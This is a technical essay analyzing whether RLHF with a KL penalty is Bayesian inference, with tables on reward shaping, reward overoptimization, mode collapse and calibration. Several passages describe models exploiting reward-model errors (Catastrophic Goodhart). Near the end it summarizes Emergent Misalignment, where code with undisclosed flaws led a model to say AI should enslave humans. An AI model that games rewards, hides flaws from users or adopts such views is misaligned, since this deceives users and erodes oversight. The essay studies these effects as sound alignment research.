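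Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of the transformation separately on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, as both readings predict, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. Applying the log-sigmoid alone, with a reference score of zero for every prompt, gave worse results than the raw reward. The Bayesian reading explains this well, since a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero and σ(r) is therefore not the probability of any event. But the other reading can explain it too, because a reward that levels off at an arbitrary reference makes training stop too early on some prompts and too late on others.

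To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to compare the log-sigmoid with other rewards that level off. A developer could cap the raw score at the reference score or, since the goal is to win, use the probability of winning as the reward, without the logarithm. With B as the reference answer and β = 1, these choices have different optima.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
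| Raw score | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Raw score, capped at B's score | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Probability of beating B | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Log-probability of beating B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Only the last row is a posterior for one win. The logarithm matters most among bad responses. If one response wins 1% of the time and another 0.01%, using the log-probability as the reward multiplies the odds between them by 100, while using the plain probability multiplies them by only 1.01. Using the logarithm here follows from the Bayesian reading but not from the goal of maximizing the number of wins. The published tests compare the log-sigmoid with the raw score and with its two parts, so they support a reward that levels off but don't show that it should follow this curve.

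Wang and colleagues also tuned the strength of the evidence in their experiments. Under a literal Bayesian reading, conditioning on one win against the reference answer requires a KL coefficient of 1. For helpfulness, they used coefficients from 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed reward, which correspond to between 7 and 49 independent wins by the same response. For harmlessness, the range was about 3.5 to 30 wins. They chose the coefficients to produce models at comparable KL distances, and needed smaller ones than for the raw reward because the transformed reward levels off. The tests therefore do not show whether the posterior for a single win, the event that motivated the transformation, makes a good language model.

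### Good on every count

Developers usually want responses with several good properties, and they commonly take a weighted sum of the raw scores for each. This lets a very high score on one property make up for a poor score on another. In the earlier example, a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same raw total as one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Adding log-probabilities favors the first response, because the sum is the log-probability that a response is good on both properties.

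Wang and colleagues tested this by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which used a combined score to choose among up to 191 answers. Best-of-n is a cleaner test of the rule for combining rewards. The transformation preserves the order of the answers when only one property is scored, so it doesn't affect which answer best-of-n picks. When two properties are combined, it can change the order, and any improvement must come from how the scores are combined, not from a difference in training.

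Wang and colleagues tried nine weights for the raw scores and reported the ones that worked best. An answer counted as a win if T5-XXL scored it above the fine-tuned model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of transformed rewards did better in both procedures. It was ahead in best-of-n and at small KL distances, where a model has little opportunity to exploit errors in the rewards, so Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to the combination rule. The lead grew at large KL distances because models trained on the raw sum began to exploit the reward models. The raw sum pushed their harmlessness scores very high, and they then exploited the helpfulness reward to keep their helpfulness scores up too. With the transformed sum, the two scores for an answer were usually closer together.

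The rule multiplies the two probabilities, which is correct only if the verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response. This assumption still allows that helpful responses may be less harmless in general. How much a violation matters depends on the probabilities. If a response has a 90% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing both is between 80% and 90%, however the verdicts are related. If a second response has chances of 45% and 99%, its chance of passing both is between 44% and 45%. The first response is therefore better by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.0. But if a response has a 50% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing both could be anything from 0 to 50%, and the exact value can't be determined from the reward models because each predicts only one verdict.

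The Bayesian version has no explicit weights, but its reference levels serve the same purpose. A lower reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other. In best-of-n, equal weights had worked best for the raw scores, so Wang and colleagues used the median as the reference for both properties. In reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. The definition of "good" for each property therefore depended partly on which weights had worked best.

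They also compared models trained for both properties at a KL divergence of about 14. Conditioning on an event with probability P moves a model by at most log(1/P), so a single event could account for that distance only if fewer than one in a million of the reference model's answers satisfied it. Passing a median on one property and a 75th percentile on the other is surely not that rare. The actual coefficients, between 0.014 and 0.11, correspond to 9 to 70 wins on each property.

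The advice to add log-probabilities follows from giving the reward a probabilistic meaning, and it would be just as sound if π0 were only a convenient starting point. An engineer whose machine needs both of its parts to work also multiplies two probabilities, without having a prior over machines. So the advice's success supports the Bayesian reading of the reward, but it isn't evidence that the reference model is a prior.

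### Sampling instead of training

If RLHF approximates a posterior, other methods of approximate inference should be able to approximate the same posterior. One family of such methods, sequential Monte Carlo, produces many partial samples in parallel and from time to time copies the promising ones and drops the others. Hwang and colleagues apply it to agents they can access only through the developer's interface, so they can't change the parameters. Several copies of the agent attempt the same task. At selected steps, a separate value model, trained on earlier attempts, estimates how much reward each attempt will still earn, and the method resamples the attempts in proportion to weights based on these estimates. If the estimates were exact and the number of attempts unlimited, the results would follow π*, even though the method doesn't train the agent.

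They tested the method, Agentic Monte Carlo, on simulated online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft), and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Benchmark | Agent | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo with 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
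| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

In most rows, making 15 attempts contributes more of the improvement than resampling does. In the last row, resampling makes the result worse. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at TextCraft that its attempts varied too little for the value model to learn from them, and that the method then discarded attempts that would have succeeded.

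Agentic Monte Carlo was also compared with GRPO on SciWorld, using the same small Qwen model for both and GRPO scores from another paper. It overtook GRPO when it had 25 attempts. We should expect this if sampling and training aim at the same distribution, but the experiment doesn't measure how close either came to it. The scores show that the method searches well, because every test ended by selecting the attempt with the highest reward. A sample from π* would instead be a random draw, in which the best attempt is only the most likely choice.

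The value model isn't exactly the one the posterior implies either. Suppose an unfinished attempt is equally likely to earn 1 more point or none. For π* at β = 0.1, its value is β log E[exp(R/β)] = 0.93, where R is the future reward, while the ordinary average is 0.5. Hwang and colleagues trained their model to predict the ordinary average because it is simpler and takes less compute, and they found that it performed well compared with the exact version. A method can apparently benefit from the Bayesian derivation without following it closely.

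Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, did measure the distance to the target. Their "twist functions" estimate how much weight the target will give to the possible endings of an unfinished text, and these estimates are used to adjust the probability of each next token. They compared this approach with PPO and with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which, like Generative Distributional Control, minimizes the divergence from the target to the model. The tasks were writing toxic stories with a very small model, writing one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium, and filling in 15 missing tokens before a given 10-token continuation. Of the four ways they tested to learn the twists, the table shows the contrastive method they introduced. Lower numbers are better.

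| Divergence | Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(model, target) | PPO | 0.98 | 1.04 | 19.37 |
| KL(model, target) | DPG | 1.09 | 0.72 | 13.27 |
| KL(model, target) | Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.93 |
| KL(target, model) | PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |
| KL(target, model) | DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| KL(target, model) | Contrastive twists | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |

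On toxic stories, PPO has the lowest KL(model, target) and the contrastive twists have the lowest KL(target, model), so each does best on the divergence it minimizes in training. In infilling, PPO's large KL(target, model) suggests that it misses many of the endings that are likely under the target, which is the narrowing that critics of the reverse divergence worry about. PPO is the standard algorithm in RLHF, but it has no general advantage in reaching the target, so someone who wants the model to match the target has a reason to try the alternatives. A developer who judges a model only by its results would want to know whether people prefer the outputs, which the divergences don't measure.

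Zhao and colleagues' general algorithm requires only a base model and a non-negative weight for each finished text. The weight can be an exponentiated reward, a yes-or-no check or anything else, and it doesn't have to represent an observed event. In their infilling task, however, the target is a real posterior, which makes exact samples available without extra work. If the base model writes 25 tokens and we treat the last 10 as the observation, the first 15 are an exact sample from the posterior given that observation. Zhao and colleagues used these samples to train the models and to calculate how far each method was from the target, and they think this is probably why DPG did best at infilling.

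An arbitrary exponentiated reward offers no such shortcut to exact samples. To turn its weights into probabilities, a developer would have to know the largest weight. With that knowledge, they could already get exact samples by drawing from the base model and rejecting each draw with the right probability. Even with a real event, exact samples may take a lot of computation if the event is rare. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Still, the literal Bayesian reading has a practical benefit, because specifying a real observation lets a developer check the inference, which usually isn't possible with a raw score.

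A target distribution can also be useful even if nobody would want a model to match it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduces RePULSe, a method for finding and suppressing rare bad answers. As a model improves, it rarely produces such answers, so ordinary reinforcement learning rarely penalizes them. RePULSe multiplies the model's probabilities by a weight that falls exponentially as the reward rises, trains a second model to sample from the resulting target distribution, and lowers the first model's probability of writing those samples. In a test where the model completed "This man is a" with two tokens, the exact probability of an offensive completion fell much lower than with standard methods, at almost the same average reward.

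In larger tests, with models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off than the other methods between average performance and the frequency of very low-scoring answers, at least where that frequency was already low. It updated the main model half as often as they did because it spent the rest of its samples on the search. The advantage depended on training until close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where convergence takes longer, RePULSe fell far behind ordinary methods that had made more updates.

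The low-reward target has the same form as π*, but with the sign of the reward reversed and the prior replaced by the current model, which changes throughout training. In limited tests, a target based on the fixed original model did worse. The method uses the target to find mistakes, so calling it a posterior would add nothing.

Fan states explicitly that, under the unified Bayesian view, methods that approximate the same posterior should perform similarly. He trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, giving each method the same budget. In a single run, a reward-weighted form of imitation solved 106 of 256 test problems, ordinary supervised training 100 and GRPO 97. The 95% interval for the reward-weighted method's lead over the best standard one runs from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points. This result fits the prediction, but a test this small would also show rough equality between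 methods with different targets.

In a separate experiment, Fan measured how closely the update directions of different training methods agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. PPO and GRPO agreed almost perfectly when the training samples came from close to the reference model, but their agreement fell to between 0.11 and 0.36 when the samples came from further away. Reward-weighted supervised training had an agreement of only 0.1 to 0.2 with GRPO, even with samples from close to the reference model. Methods that share a target can therefore take different paths towards it, and if training stops early, the result may depend on the path.

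Some of these methods came from the Bayesian reading. Hwang and colleagues start from the equivalence with inference and look for other tools that inference offers. But anyone who accepts the training objective J has a reason to sample from π*, because π* maximizes J. When no training takes place, a regularization theorist loses some of the usual reasons for the penalty, since an unchanged model can't forget its skills or become unstable. Distrust of the reward is still reason enough not to move too far from the reference model's usual behavior.

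### Replacing the KL penalty

The two readings differ most clearly on whether developers may use a different penalty. On the regularization reading, KL is one measure of distance among many, and developers should replace it if another restrains the policy better. On the Bayesian reading, changing the penalty in J changes the target posterior, though developers can still approach a given posterior by minimizing whichever divergence is convenient, as DPG does.

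Many alternatives to KL have an optimum of the form

π(y) = π0(y) g((r(y) − λ)/β),

where g is an increasing function that depends on the penalty, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The value of λ depends on the reference model. With the usual KL penalty, g is an exponential, so λ contributes only a constant factor, which cancels. With other penalties it doesn't cancel, and the effect of the "evidence" on the odds between two responses then depends on the prior. Bayes' rule doesn't allow that.

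The chi-squared penalty, for instance, is half the average under π0 of (π(y)/π0(y) − 1)². As long as no probability would become negative, its optimum is

π(y) = π0(y) (1 + (r(y) − m)/β),

where m is the reference model's average reward. Probability now grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. For A, B and C with β = 1, this gives 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The odds of C against A have increased by a factor of 5. If the reference model had given all three responses equal probability, A would have dropped to zero and the factor would have been infinite.

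The chi-squared penalty might protect a developer against rare errors. In the earlier example, the reference model writes a piece of nonsense once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model scores it at 7. With the KL penalty, the nonsense received 10% of the probability at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.5. With the chi-squared penalty, it receives 0.08% and 0.15%. The chi-squared penalty would also limit a rare response that deserved its high score, so the better penalty depends on whether high scores for rare responses are more often right or wrong. A regularization theorist can investigate that directly. A Bayesian would say that, instead of changing the penalty, the developer should correct the likelihood by allowing for the chance that a high score is wrong.

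Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how badly the KL penalty can fail. They write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls, then some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model (the model before training). If true quality is light-tailed and the error causes the heavy tail, such a model may be no better than the reference model.

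For example, suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses is worthless but scores 1,000. A model that writes such responses 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Suppose also that one in a trillion is worthless but scores a million. Writing one of these in every 100,000 responses gains the same 10 points, at a divergence of only 0.00015. More extreme errors allow the same gain at a smaller divergence, and the model behaves normally almost all the time. The chi-squared penalty, however, is about 50 in both cases. The gain in average reward can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward under π0 multiplied by the square root of twice this penalty. This limits how far a model can exploit errors if the standard deviation is finite, though it doesn't guarantee any improvement in true quality.

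If the reward is heavy-tailed under π0, then Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β, and the Bayesian posterior π* doesn't exist. A real language model with a length limit has only finitely many responses, so Z is finite, but a few extreme reward errors could still dominate it. A literal log-likelihood can't cause this problem because it never exceeds zero.

Exact conditioning isn't safe either. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, which is an ordinary Bayesian update on a yes-or-no event. They prove that if the reward errors are independent of true quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true quality of the kept responses falls back to its level before filtering as the threshold rises. The same thing happens over a limited range of thresholds in a simpler case, where true quality follows a bell curve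 with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model mistakenly adds 100 points to one response in 1,000, whatever its quality.

| Threshold | Share of kept responses with the error | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Every row is a correct posterior given that the score exceeds the threshold. Quality still rises and then collapses as the threshold increases, as it does when a model overoptimizes a learned reward, because a very high score mostly indicates an error by the reward model. A careful Bayesian would condition on high quality and treat the score as fallible evidence of it, but that requires a model of the reward model's errors.

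The KL penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if true quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as β falls towards zero. They therefore examined the tails of two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did a smaller reward model's scores for random tokens. Only Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting, because using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

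These measurements suggest that catastrophic failure wasn't a danger for those reward models, although light-tailed scores don't prove light-tailed errors. The guarantee also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works with faulty rewards. That is a problem for regularization theorists who credit this penalty with the success and for Bayesians who credit the posterior.

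An alternative to the KL penalty may need to measure something different as well as use a different formula. Laidlaw and colleagues, cited by Kwa and colleagues, found that penalizing changes in an agent's choice of actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalizing changes in how often the agent reaches each state instead. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty on these state frequencies is still weak against heavy tails.

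Their own remedy is a reward that is light-tailed or has an upper bound, which the log-sigmoid provides. Here the Bayesian advice about the reward makes up for a weakness in the advice about the penalty. The protection still depends on β. One win against an answer that scores 0 at most doubles the share of the nonsense that scores 7. But 7 wins, the weakest setting Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness, raise that share from 0.01% to 1.3%. At 49 wins, their strongest setting, the model would write almost nothing but that nonsense.

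## What the Bayesian reading predicts about the trained model

Advice about training can be good for reasons unrelated to Bayes' rule, so the trained model may offer a better test of the Bayesian reading. The Bayesian and regularization readings share the same formula for π*, so only predictions that go beyond that formula can favor the Bayesian reading.

### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

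Korbak and colleagues conceded that their account didn't yet explain Bai and colleagues' finding that average reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence, but the formula for π* explains much of it. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Multiplying that curve by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean at m + s²/β. The gain in average reward is therefore s²/β, and the KL divergence from the reference model is s²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

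gain = s √(2 KL).

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the sum of the forward and reverse divergences determines the gain exactly, whatever the shape of the rewards. This takes two lines to check. At the optimum, log(π*(y)/π0(y)) equals r(y)/β − log Z. Subtracting the average of this under π0 from its average under π* removes log Z and leaves

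gain = β [KL(π*, π0) + KL(π0, π*)].

For normally distributed rewards, the two divergences are equal, which gives the square-root rule again. The rewards of A, B and C are far from normally distributed, but the rule is still approximately correct. Their standard deviation under π0 is 0.67.

| β | KL(π*, π0) | Actual gain | s √(2 KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
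| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| towards 0 | 2.30 | 1.50 | 1.44 |

The rule fails for a yes-or-no check that the reference model rarely passes. If the reference model passes 2% of the time, s is 0.14. The optimal policy that passes 50% of the time has a KL divergence of 1.27 from the reference model, so the rule predicts a gain of 0.22, but the actual gain is 0.48. Whether the square-root rule holds therefore depends on how rewards are distributed under the reference model, and we shouldn't expect it to hold when models train on hard problems with right or wrong answers.

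These calculations compare optima for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured reward along a training run. Under the idealized update rule from the discussion of early stopping, every step lands on the optimum for some β, so a run would trace the same curve. Real networks may take another path. However, Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the square root of the KL divergence also limits the reward gain of non-optimal policies, provided that the rewards under π0 have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For normally distributed rewards the limit is s √(2 KL), so a run that gains less has moved further from π0 than its gain required. A developer could estimate s by sampling the reference model and compare this limit with the run. This would test the optimizer but wouldn't help decide between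 the two readings.

A Bayesian who knew β from the observation would expect training to end at one particular point, but Bai and colleagues' result is about the path training takes to get there.

### A narrow target or a missed one

Korbak and colleagues claim that treating the model as a distribution explains why penalized training preserves fluency and variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves one version of this claim, that the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference model does. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But that probability can be very small. At β = 0.1, the optimum for A, B and C gives C a probability above 99.9%.

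In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to the target distribution. The usual explanation is that the reverse KL divergence lets a model settle on a few good responses. They show that switching to a forward penalty needn't help, because the penalty also determines which distribution is optimal. According to the abstract, penalties in either direction tend to specify concentrated targets in two common situations, when β is small and when correct answers all earn the same reward.

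When two responses earn equal rewards, π* keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model writes one correct proof 99 times as often as another, the optimum keeps that ratio at every β. Korbak and colleagues would describe this as preserving the prior, though someone searching for rare proofs would see a lack of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a method that defines a target with several peaks and trains towards it. They still describe reinforcement learning as distribution matching, as Korbak and colleagues do, but they reject the usual target.

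Dymetman shows how a model can lose variety even when the target is broad. In his example, sequences consist of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if the first and last tokens match. The reference model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. The model in training chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third. Its entropy, a measure of variety, starts at about 3.1, equivalent to choosing evenly among 22 sequences. The filtered model's entropy is 2.0, equivalent to about seven sequences. At β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous token. At β = 0.01, it writes 000 in 99.6% of cases, and its entropy is 0.04.

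Other models in the same limited family are much closer to the filtered model. The total variation distance from the filtered model (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.67 for the collapsed model and 0.37 for the closest model Dymetman found. But these alternatives write more invalid sequences. Only 39% of the sequences are valid from the one that minimizes the forward divergence from the filtered model. At small β, models with near-perfect validity score best under the objective, so the collapsed model is the best available solution to the problem the developer posed.

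A similar limitation can make tiny differences in reward decisive. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group a model's attempts at a problem into strategies, which are sets of attempts that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. They prove that if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum gives that strategy nearly all the probability. Suppose the reference model uses one strategy 10% of the time, and that strategy succeeds on 90.7% of attempts while the alternatives succeed on 90%. At β = 0.001, this 0.007 lead in reward multiplies the strategy's odds by about 1,100 and raises its share to over 99%.

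That calculation assumes training can only change how often the model uses each strategy. If training could raise the probability of each correct attempt separately, π* would multiply the odds between the strategies by 0.907/0.9, or about 1.01, at any small β. So the target is broad for individual responses but extremely narrow for a network that can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed.

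The path that training takes can also reduce variety. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a model with a separate adjustable score for each response, whose probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. When small gradient steps raise the average reward, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of responses i and j changes at the rate

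p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j),

where a is a response's reward minus the current average. Suppose that a check fails A and passes B and C. At the start, B and C both have an advantage of 0.6, but B receives three times the push because it is three times as probable. If we follow the equation until the model answers A only 1% of the time, B has 95% and C has 4%, although they earn the same reward. The filtered model would give them 75% and 25%.

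Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. In a model this simple, the penalty does more. For any β above zero, the objective has a single maximum at π*, so training for long enough would restore C, though that may take impractically long. When Dymetman repeated his experiment with a family that did contain the target and computed every gradient exactly, the model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a model trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

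*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in a small transformer that learned to find paths through a graph of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model's paths kept getting less varied even after it reached perfect accuracy on the training problems, since training amounts to imitating whichever correct paths the model happens to sample. Adding the penalty preserved variety but reduced accuracy somewhat.

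Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from a larger model in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tested it on 200 others. The model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty solved many more problems than the starting model on the first attempt, but fewer when both were given 16 attempts. On one problem, all 16 proofs from the model trained without the penalty were identical. Training using GRPO with β = 0.1 improved the model's first attempts and kept its ability to solve a wide range of problems, which supports the practical claim that a penalty protects variety.

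Kruszewski and colleagues also trained models directly towards the filtered model, using divergences that range from nearly forward to nearly reverse KL. Runs close to the reverse end matched ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts, while those close to the forward end solved the most problems within 256 attempts. After one run near the forward end, the model lost the ability to solve only three of the problems the starting model could solve. All these runs had the same target, so their differences in variety must have another source. They attribute these differences to the divergence and the limits of what the network can represent, but leave open how much comes from different training paths. Their evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

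The direction of the penalty matters in a similar way in the ARMOR experiments on mathematical reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that, after 100 further training steps, raising β sharply reduced the reverse divergence, which the penalty measures, but reduced the forward divergence much less. The forward divergence rises when the model becomes unlikely to produce responses that the reference model would have produced.

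So developers need to distinguish two failures. If the target is narrow, a better optimizer will only make the model narrower, and the remedy is a larger β or a different reward. If the target is broad but training has missed it, the remedy is a different divergence, a more flexible network or more gradual training. Developers can test for the second failure because, at π*, log(π(y)/π0(y)) is a linear function of the reward. Two equally rewarded responses to the same prompt should therefore have gained or lost probability by the same factor. In the example with 95% for B and 4% for C, B has gained a factor of 3.2 and C has lost more than half its probability, so training has missed the target.

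Korbak and colleagues separate modeling from inference, which makes this diagnosis natural. But the diagnosis doesn't need a prior, and some remedies don't need one either. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the model currently produces that outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. This target distribution doesn't include the reference model. In a simulated grid with four equally good regions, their method ended about a ninth as far from the target as GRPO did.

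### Calibration after fine-tuning

Korbak and colleagues gave calibration as a reason to want a full distribution, because the probabilities of large language models had turned out to match how often the models were right. Even an exact Bayesian update need not preserve this property.

If a model can't tell apart a large group of two-option questions, and the first option is correct for 70% of them, a calibrated model chooses the first option 70% of the time. Conditioning its answers on approval by a rater who approves all correct answers and no others raises that share. The rater approves the first option 70% of the time and the second 30%, so the first option's share of approved answers is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. A model that matches this posterior chooses the first option 84% of the time, although that option is correct for only 70% of the questions.

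As in the example of Sydney and Canberra, the posterior describes approved answers, not how likely each answer is to be correct. The usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one widens the gap when β is small. Under this reward, the two options have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, and at β = 0.1 the best policy that treats these questions alike chooses the first option 99% of the time.

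Pretraining pushes in the opposite direction, because its loss on such questions is lowest when the model gives the first option exactly 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this argument from single tokens to the meanings of whole answers, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. It predicts that models trained on this loss will be calibrated if they can tell from the question alone how their answers are likely to be distributed. The prediction also covers supervised fine-tuning, so a typical reference model may still be calibrated. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or training on checkable answers, though it doesn't rule it out. In the paper's experiments, base models were usually calibrated in this sense, and reinforcement learning broke the calibration.

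Earlier measurements showed the same pattern. In its GPT-4 report (2023), OpenAI reported that expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Averaging over several phrasings of a question did little to improve the base model's calibration, which suggests the model was already well calibrated on each phrasing.

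*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the sampling temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. Treating RLHF as a Bayesian update suggests why one temperature might be enough. If a model is calibrated, a perfect rater approves each option as often as the model chooses it, so conditioning on one approval squares the probabilities before rescaling. A temperature of 2 exactly reverses this, and a temperature of 2.5 would reverse one and a half approvals. This is only an analogy, because the training used a learned reward and the tests covered other questions, but it shows that a mild Bayesian update could produce overconfidence of this size.

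Some of the later evidence doesn't fit a uniform sharpening. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. No single temperature would correct confidence that depends on who proposed the answer. The paper also points to sycophancy, where a model shifts its confidence towards what the user believes, and to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better policy.

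Poor calibration therefore weakens one of Korbak and colleagues' reasons for wanting that posterior, but it doesn't refute the Bayesian reading. The loss of calibration follows from the formula alone, so someone who reads the formula as regularization would expect it too.

### The order of training stages

If RLHF stages are Bayesian updates, their order shouldn't matter. The formula implies this when each stage reaches its optimum and uses the previous stage's model as its reference, because the rewards then add in the exponent.

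Suppose one reward gives a point to B only and another gives a point to C only. The table shows the probabilities of A, B and C after training on both. In the first two rows, both stages reach their optimum with β = 1. In the last row, each response has its own adjustable score, there is no penalty, and each reward gets two gradient steps with a step size of 10.

| Procedure | B's reward first | C's reward first |
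|---|---|---|
| Second stage uses the new model as its reference | 0.36, 0.48, 0.16 | 0.36, 0.48, 0.16 |
| Second stage uses the original π0 | 0.51, 0.26, 0.23 | 0.40, 0.54, 0.07 |
| Two gradient steps per reward, no penalty | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.08, 0.28, 0.64 |

If the second stage uses the original reference model again, its optimum depends only on the second reward. With a few large gradient steps, the first reward dominates instead, because the first stage leaves the response favored by the second reward with so little probability that the second stage barely changes it.

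Supervised fine-tuning, the usual first stage, is not a tilt, because given enough capacity and training its optimum is the distribution of the example answers, whatever model it started from. Doing it after RLHF would therefore erase the effects of RLHF on those prompts, whereas the order of Bayesian updates doesn't affect the result. This counts against Korbak's suggestion that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are successive updates on evidence about human preferences, at least where fine-tuning runs to its optimum.

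Evidence on whether order matters in the reinforcement learning stages is mostly indirect. Dymetman's result with a moderate β first is a small, clean example of path dependence, since the two procedures aim at the same final optimum but reach different results. Huang and colleagues mention that their mathematics model deteriorated quickly when they measured the penalty from the original base model rather than from the best version so far. Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing whether the path matters in larger models by moving gradually from a nearly forward to a nearly reverse divergence, but leave this for future work.

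A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same two rewards in opposite orders, resetting the reference between stages, and compare the probabilities the copies give to the same responses. If the probabilities matched, training would have followed the formula; otherwise, at least one run would not have reached its optimum. Neither result would show that the rewards were evidence, because Ortega's conditions require more than agreement between the two orders.

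### New prompts and a shared author

The most distinctively Bayesian prediction is about prompts that training never covered. The formula gives a separate optimum for each prompt, so it doesn't constrain the model's answers to those prompts. If developers added them to the penalty without rewarding any answers, the optimum for them would be the unchanged reference model.

We can predict changes on new prompts if we also assume that a language model has an implicit belief about what kind of author is writing, and that training updates this belief. Suppose the prior probability of a malicious author is 1%, and that a malicious author asked for routine code inserts a security flaw half the time, while an ordinary author does so 5% of the time. Each flawed program in training then multiplies the odds of malice by 10. After three flawed programs the probability is 91%, and we would expect the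 model to give malicious answers even to questions unrelated to code.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found something like this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't disclose. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the misalignment disappeared. The shared-author hypothesis explains this because a helpful author would also write flawed code for such a class, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the belief about the author shouldn't change.

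Developers use this effect deliberately in inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, and they remove it afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the assistant always spoke Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

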